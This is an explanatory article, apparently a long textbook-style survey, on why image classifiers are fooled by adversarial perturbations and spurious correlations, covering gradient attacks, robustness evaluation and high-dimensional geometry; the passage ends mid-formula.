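# Adversarial and Spurious Patterns in Image Classification: Why Classifiers Generalise Without Understanding What They See

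## Images as points in a high-dimensional space, and how classifiers learn from them

Image classification means giving a digital picture a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a list. Nobody has managed to write rules that pick out cats, so engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled and adjust a program until its answers match the labels. Since about 2012 the best such programs have been neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The best now label more than nine in ten unseen pictures correctly on standard tests, but they also fail in ways that people mostly don't. A change to the pixels too small to see can switch the label, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. An unusual background or a different camera can also switch the label. Backgrounds cause errors when a classifier relies on a spurious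 correlation, which is a link between something in the pictures and the label that holds in the dataset but not where the classifier is used.

### A picture as a point

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector, or equivalently a point with 3,072 coordinates. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes files that store images this way, each as a row of 3,072 bytes with all the red values first, then the green, then the blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photographs, a picture has 150,528 coordinates.

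Image space is the set of all possible images of a given size. For 32 by 32 images whose pixels are only black or white, it contains about 10^308 images, compared with roughly 10^97 elementary particles in the visible universe (Krishna, 2026, *Lecture 2*, from a University of Washington course on deep learning). With full colour, the count is 256^3072, or about 10^7398. Nearly all of these images look like television static, and photographs of recognisable things take up a tiny part of the space.

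To say how far apart two images are, subtract one from the other and measure the difference, δ, with a norm. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |δᵢ|.

Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 then means that no value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. But all 3,072 values can move at once, each up or down, and if they all move by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes instead of each change separately. A limit of 0.5 would allow one value to shift by half its range, leaving a coloured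 dot, or every value in the picture to shift by a little over 2 steps.

The particular limits are conventions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 classifiers built to withstand such changes, uses the standard limits of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for 32 by 32 pictures, and 4/255 in L-infinity for larger photographs. On a 224 by 224 photograph, even 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 6.1, because the L2 length combines changes across more coordinates.

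Neither norm measures how similar two pictures look to a person. Krishna shows a portrait next to three copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, and all three are the same pixel distance from the original. Moving the camera slightly changes every pixel. So if the distance is small enough, a person will see the same thing in both pictures, but a large distance doesn't mean the pictures look different. Limits like 8/255 cover only a small share of the changes that a person would ignore.

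### Scores, probabilities and regions

A classifier is a function that takes an image's coordinates and returns one score per class. The simplest kind is the linear classifier f(x) = Wx + b, where x is the image, W is a table of weights and b adds a constant to each score. With ten classes and 3,072 coordinates, W has 30,720 entries. Krishna works through an example with a four-pixel picture whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The same sum with the "dog" weights gives 437.9, so the classifier labels the picture "dog".

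The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by their sum. In an example from Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), the correct class has a score of 3.2 and two wrong classes have scores of 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, so the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

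A classifier returns an answer for every point in image space, so it divides the whole space into regions, one or more for each label. Even an image of static gets a label, unless the designers have added a way for the classifier to decline. The surfaces between regions are called decision boundaries. They are flat for a linear classifier, but they can bend for a neural network, which stacks many linear layers with simple non-linear functions in between.

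### What training does

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In the Stanford example that is −log(0.13), or 2.04. The loss would be 0 if the classifier were certain of the right answer, and log(10), about 2.3, if it spread its probability evenly over ten classes. Training lowers the average loss over all the training pictures.

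The method is gradient descent. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction, takes the next batch of pictures, and repeats this many thousands of times. (The same calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each *pixel*. Ordinary training makes no use of it, but an attacker can.)

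For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is that class's predicted probability minus 1, here 0.13 − 1 = −0.87. In a linear classifier, one step therefore raises each weight of the correct class in proportion to 0.87 times the value of the pixel it multiplies. If the picture shows a cat on a carpet, the weights for "cat" rise on bright carpet pixels just as they do on bright cat pixels. Over many pictures, the carpet's contributions cancel out if carpets appear equally often with every label, but not if they appear mostly with cats. The last layer of a deep network learns in the same way, with the outputs of earlier layers in place of pixels.

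Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an image x and returns a number. A feature could be how furry the picture looks, or the strength of a faint ripple that no person would notice. They code two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, and measure the usefulness of a feature f by the average of y·f(x) over the data. In their model, only this usefulness matters to the loss, regardless of whether a person could see the feature or would accept it as a reason for the label.

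With cross-entropy, once a feature has brought the probability of the right answer close to 1, the factor that was 0.87 above shrinks towards 0 and the weights hardly change. A second feature, even if it is better, then has little influence on training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this loss as encouraging networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

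### Test sets, generalisation and distribution shift

A low loss on the training pictures proves very little. A program that memorised every training picture, and labelled new ones by copying the closest match, would get its own training set entirely right. For this reason researchers split their labelled pictures at random, train on one part and keep back another, the test set, until the end. (They often keep a third part, the validation set, for choosing between designs.)

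Researchers want to know the probability L(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y) that a classifier f mislabels a new picture x with label y, drawn from the same distribution D as the training pictures. Nobody can compute this probability directly, so they estimate it with the error rate on a test set. With 10,000 test pictures, the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point either way. Unless another distribution is named, generalisation means accuracy on unseen images from the same distribution as the training images.

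Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of what such a test cannot detect. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and label, so it had learned position. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule, and no number of extra test pictures from the same source would have shown which rule the network had learned.

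The rearranged pictures are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is later given. Measuring how much shift lowers accuracy in practice requires larger datasets, and two recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (six animals, four vehicles), with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the dataset from an annual recognition challenge. ImageNet (2012) supplied 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories for the challenge, plus 50,000 validation photographs, which most published scores are based on. The best ordinary accuracies that Bunzel lists are 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

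In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they reported that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops were too large to be due to chance. Years of tuning models to the old test images didn't explain them either, because that would have made newer models improve less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was that the new images differed from the old ones, even though the test sets were meant to be equivalent.

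Much of this shift came from measurement error. The 2019 team matched old and new ImageNet pictures on the share of human annotators who agreed with each picture's label, estimated from about ten annotators per picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, noticed that the new pictures came from a pool with more confusing images, so a high share there was more often due to chance. They asked 40 annotators about each picture and found average agreement of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The drop is weaker evidence of brittle classifiers than it first seemed, because the new pictures were harder for people too.

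Other test sets deliberately use pictures that differ from the training pictures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses a typical selection of sketches, artistic renditions, and unaltered photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, along with the 2019 replication. Recent networks still lose accuracy on some of these. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large network that learned its features from images without labels. With a linear classifier on top, it scores 88.4% on ImageNet's validation pictures, 81.4% on the replication and 71.3% on sketches. On ObjectNet, a test set that varies background, rotation and viewpoint, it scores 79.0%, up from 66.4% for its predecessor.

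### The networks

A network's design affects which features it can easily learn. For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and if the pattern moves, the response moves with it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their star-and-moon network was not convolutional, and that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using position.

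The vision transformer has far fewer assumptions about images built into it than a convolutional network does. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches (196 of them for a 224 by 224 picture with patches 16 pixels wide) and fed these to the kind of network that language models use for words. Any patch can interact with any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from data how the patches are positioned relative to one another. When trained on ImageNet alone, these networks scored a few percentage points lower in accuracy than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the convolutional networks.

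CLIP replaced category labels with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained an image network and a text network together so that each image's vector would lie close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch. To classify a picture, a user writes out the class names and picks the one whose vector lies closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures. The text provides a richer training signal than a list of 1,000 categories, but training still favours whatever in the picture helps to predict the text.

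### The puzzle

A classifier that labels 99.5% of unseen CIFAR-10 pictures correctly has not memorised them, but it can still mislabel a cat when each pixel value moves by 3% of its range or when the cat is on a beach. Neither change would mislead someone who knows what a cat looks like, so these errors suggest that the classifier hasn't learned the category, despite its high score. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how a network that learns no high-level concepts could generalise so well.

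## Adversarial examples: small changes that alter the label

Spammers and malware writers design their messages and files to get past classifiers, so computer security researchers had a practical reason to study how that works. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues kept the classifier's weights fixed and used gradient descent to change the input, rather than the weights as in training. They changed the input to lower the classifier's score for "malicious", pulling it back whenever it went beyond a set distance from the original.

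They first showed this on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s. The method made the classifier label a "3" as a "7" by changing the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white. The altered digit looked little like a 7.

The more practical test used PDF files and classifiers that counted keywords in them. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't remove them without risking a broken file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker couldn't see inside the classifier and instead used the slopes of a stand-in's score, after training the stand-in on 100 files that the real classifier had labelled. Neural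 networks were much harder to fool at first because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, which left the search with no slope to follow. Far more malicious files got through when the search included a term that pulled them towards typical harmless files.

Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached similar changes from a different question. They wanted to know whether a network that labels a picture correctly also labels all the pictures very close to it correctly. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the change r with the smallest L2 length such that

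f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the label towards l, and they tuned c to find the smallest change that worked. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network. AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than 2 of a pixel value's 255 steps. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

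### Whose label counts

In words, an adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation, chosen to change the classifier's label while a person's label stays the same. Turning this into a formula requires a decision about which labels to compare. Write f for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original picture and x′ for a picture within distance ε of it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use:

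- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's label for the new picture differs from its label for the old one.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's label for the new picture is wrong.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label for the new picture differs from the true label of the old one.

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and the change does not alter the true label. Otherwise they can disagree. Suppose that a short extra stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and that a perfect classifier changes its label accordingly. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, by which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

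The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules on strings of random bits, such as one where the correct answer is "yes" when the first two bits are both 1. A classifier that answers "yes" only when the first twenty bits are all 1 looks robust under prediction change, because an attacker has to flip about ten bits on average to change its answer. But about one flip on average is enough to make it wrong. The classifier nearly always answers "no", so the attacker only has to make the first two bits 1, which changes the correct answer to "yes".

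Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that the three definitions nearly coincide in practice, because good classifiers usually label x correctly and tiny changes rarely alter what a picture shows. That seems right for limits like 8/255, but few experiments check this assumption. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) do check it in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The true label in their artificial task follows from a formula, so they recompute it after each attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

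### The gradient-sign method and PGD

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for picture x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε then moves every pixel value by the full amount that an L-infinity limit allows, in the direction that raises the loss.

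The arithmetic is easy to follow in Krishna's four-pixel picture, where the "cat" weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. To raise the cat score with a limit of 8 steps per value, add 8 to the first, third and fourth values and subtract 8 from the second. The score rises by 8 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0), or 22.4, and no other change within the limit raises it more. In a neural network the slopes themselves change as the picture changes, so one step is only an approximation. (It worked well enough that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too close to linear.)

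Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an L-infinity limit, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

and the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
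2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any value that has gone too far back to the edge of the limit, and any value outside the valid range back into it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the label is still correct, start again from another random point.

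If a red value is 120, ε is 8 steps and α is 2, the value can rise to at most 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the slope stays positive, it goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. For an L2 limit, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

PGD finds only a local peak of the loss, so a much higher one could exist elsewhere within the limit. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The peaks were far apart, but for any one picture and network they had nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

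This describes an *untargeted* attack, where any wrong label will do. In a *targeted* attack, as in the ostrich examples, the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance and moves down the slope of L(x, t) instead of up the slope of L(x, y). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks need only a modestly larger change than untargeted ones, even with 1,000 categories, and that the gap narrows as image resolution increases.

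### Confidence, transfer and universal perturbations

Classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient-sign method to change each MNIST pixel by at most a quarter of its range, and a neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read these digits easily, because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 87.15%, and the average probability on the wrong labels was 96.6%. Rejecting low-confidence answers would therefore not have caught most of these errors.

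A picture altered to fool one network often fools another as well, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two separate halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Transfer was weak when they altered test digits just enough to fool the first network every time. The second network misclassified 5.9% of these digits, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes by a little over half raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7% errors.

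Different classifiers also tend to make the same errors on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Unrelated quirks in the two classifiers wouldn't produce that much agreement.

A single perturbation can change a classifier's labels for most photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such a perturbation, v, with an algorithm that goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If adding v doesn't yet change a photograph's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and projects v back to the size limit. They ran it on 10,000 ImageNet training photographs with an L-infinity limit of 10 out of 255, then tested the result on the 50,000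 validation photographs. For six networks, it changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. A perturbation made for any one of these networks also changed at least 39% of the labels on each of the others.

These figures use the prediction-change definition, so they include photographs that the network had already mislabelled and overstate the number of new errors. The changes are also larger than today's usual ImageNet limit of 4 steps. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that people can often just make out a distortion of about 4%, which is why the original team wrote "quasi-imperceptible". Still, an explanation that treats each adversarial example as a separate accident near one picture can't account for a single pattern that works on most pictures.

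### Fooling images

Networks can also give confident wrong labels to images that didn't start as real pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that look like nothing in particular but that networks label with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the image the network scores highest for each category. On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds turned random static into images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

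ImageNet was harder, with a median confidence for static of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 of the 1,000 categories reached 99%. The team then switched to an encoding that tends to produce regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, and the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contain a feature of the category, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball". Some also fooled a second network.

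Goodfellow and colleagues showed that random noise can fool a classifier of small images, without any search for images that work. They gave an MNIST network 10,000 samples of noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A radial basis function network, an older design whose scores fall towards zero away from the examples it has learned, never did this. When it misclassified adversarial digits, its average confidence was only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly.

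Fooling images have no original picture and no correct label to preserve, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense defined above. But they show that a classifier can be highly confident in a label for images very far from any real picture, as well as for images very close to one.

### Noise, ordinary mistakes and ambiguous pictures

Adversarial perturbations often look like static, but random static of the same size has almost no effect on a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The effect depends on the direction of the change in image space, and a random direction is almost never harmful.

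Adversarial errors also differ from a classifier's ordinary test errors. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compares the two on a task where the true label of any picture can be computed. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million generated drawings of curves to detect whether the curve crosses itself, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. They then estimated how much they would have to alter each test curve before the right answer changed. For 53% of the drawings that the network got wrong, the smallest change they tested was enough, compared with 6% of drawings overall. These were also hard cases for people, such as curves that only just cross.

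A PGD attack that made barely visible changes to the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86%. The drawings it succeeded on were no closer to the true boundary than drawings in general, and many had a large, obvious loop. One artificial task isn't enough to show what happens with photographs, but its labels are exact, unlike ImageNet's.

Some pictures have more than one right label. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. A classifier that switches between "dog" and "cherry" on such a picture hasn't made the kind of mistake this section is about. A perturbation can also make a picture ambiguous if the limit on pixel changes is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

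### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under *every* perturbation within the limit. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, follows a typical procedure, running 20 PGD steps from each of three random starts and counting a picture as misclassified if any of the three succeeds. The attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it.

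Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the gradient-sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues also criticise an earlier defence whose inventors reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, but tested it only with the gradient-sign method. At that limit an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, and a classifier can label the grey picture correctly for only one class, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

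Running PGD for more steps doesn't always help. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains how the attack can stall. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no slope to follow. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the slope was rounded to zero for nearly every pixel value. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant changed none of its labels but made the same attack succeed far more often. Researchers call this loss of a usable slope gradient masking. The flat scores that protected neural networks in the 2013 malware experiments were an early case.

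To make such failures less likely, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user:

- The first is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best picture found so far.
- The second is the same method with a different loss. It takes the gap between the correct label's score and a target label's score and divides it by another gap among the highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. It runs against nine target labels in turn.
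- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and keeps those that help, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. Some of those papers had followed published guidelines for careful testing, so the inflated figures weren't all due to carelessness.

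Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, allows for this by listing both each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

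## How much high dimensionality explains

Some explanations for adversarial examples start from the high dimensionality of images. A 224 by 224 colour photograph, for example, has 150,528 coordinates. If high dimensionality were enough to cause adversarial examples, no training method could eliminate them. But if it only makes them possible, the cause lies in the images or the networks, and better training might help.

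### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier. As in the four-pixel example, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full limit ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then rises by

ε · m · n,

where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average size of a weight.

With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the score rises by about 5.9. Each pixel value has moved by one step out of 255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this is enough to raise the probability the classifier gives the wrong label from 5% to 95%. Static of the same size has much less effect because its signs are random, so most of the changes cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical change in the score is then ε · m · √n, or about 0.015, which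 is 388 times smaller.

This argument does not require a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

The argument's weakness is that it holds m fixed while n grows. If every pixel becomes a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, there are four times as many coordinates, but a classifier with weights a quarter as large gives every picture the same score as before, and ε · m · n doesn't change. So extra coordinates only help the attacker if the classifier puts weight on patterns that hardly vary in real pictures. The argument explains how tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect on its score, but not why training produces weights that allow this.

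The linear explanation also fits deep networks only roughly. If a network were exactly linear around a picture, a single gradient-sign step would be the best possible attack and further steps would gain nothing. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks with many steps work better, as they did against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted that a deep network with enough units, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant around each training picture and still gives different pictures different labels. They blamed the near-linear behaviour of real networks on design choices that make them easier to train, and those choices are unrelated to the number of pixels.

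### Concentration of measure

A second argument, which does not require linearity, relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills a sizeable share of the space. If a plane through the centre cuts a sphere of radius 1 in half, 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of that plane in three dimensions. In 500 dimensions, about 97% does, so a random point in one half is almost always a short step from the other half. Mathematicians have proved that any other region covering half of the surface has at least as much of the sphere within a given distance of it as a half-sphere does.

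Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this using a task with unambiguous labels. In 500 dimensions, points at distance 1 from the origin belong to one class and points at distance 1.3 to the other. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step so that its true class never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

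They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can't exceed roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where p is the classifier's accuracy on that sphere and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would mean cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The limit applies to every classifier regardless of its design, and the networks they trained came close to it.

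However, it depends on the classifier making some errors. One of their networks, which squares its inputs and so suits the task, reached a perfect solution after 50 million training points and so had no adversarial examples. With only 1 million training points, 325 of the 500 numbers that define the same network's boundary were outside the correct range. Its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet it had adversarial examples.

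The limit doesn't carry over to real pictures in this form. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times further away than the network's were, at a similar error rate.

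### A bound for every classifier, and its condition

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. They treat pictures as points in a cube where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. U is the peak density of a class: it is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube, and larger if its pictures crowd together. Take any classifier that gives the class's label to at most half of the cube. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already, or within L2 distance ε of a picture with a different label, with a probability of at least

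1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected to π from its proof.)

At ε = 2, the fraction multiplying U is about 0.00000028. If U is 1, practically every picture has an adversarial example within that distance. If U is a million, the guarantee falls to 72% of pictures. Above 3.6 million, the expression is negative and guarantees nothing. Very little crowding is enough to pass that point. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a class that evenly fills a box using 99.5% of each coordinate's range has a U of about 4.9 million. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, the guarantee disappears once U passes 7.

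The theorem also uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's label for the changed picture with the true label of the *original*. Some of the changes it counts could therefore turn a picture of a cat into one that really shows a dog, especially when ε is large.

Shafahi and colleagues knew that photographs might have an enormous U, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. One of their replies is that an attacker can first add slight random noise, which spreads the class out, and then attack the noisy pictures. But they found that dimension isn't the main factor. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier stays exactly as vulnerable if ε grows in proportion to the picture's width. Ordinary training did much worse on the enlarged digits, so they attribute the drop to the training.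 They also compared 56 by 56 digits (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 coordinates). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to more varied pictures and hence a lower U.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked when a robust classifier can exist. Their first answer is that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its pictures fit into a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. A picture is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region with its label, so nearly all of a robustly classified class must lie that far in. In high dimensions, hardly any of a region's volume does. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1%, for instance, leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

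Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because both classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised in sets that overlap little, even after each set is expanded by 2ε. In their example, one class is concentrated around a single point on a sphere and the other covers the rest of the surface. U is infinite, so the earlier bound is vacuous, and a flat cut separates the classes robustly. Their proof doesn't provide a general method for finding such a classifier.

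*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that, although most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies next to its boundary, natural pictures might all sit near the centre. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, reads the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. On this reading, the theorems would be a sufficient explanation only for pictures spread out much more evenly than photographs are.

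### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided assumptions about how photographs are distributed. They took one correctly classified picture and added random noise to it, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. If the boundary is flat and the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error lies at a distance of

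−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

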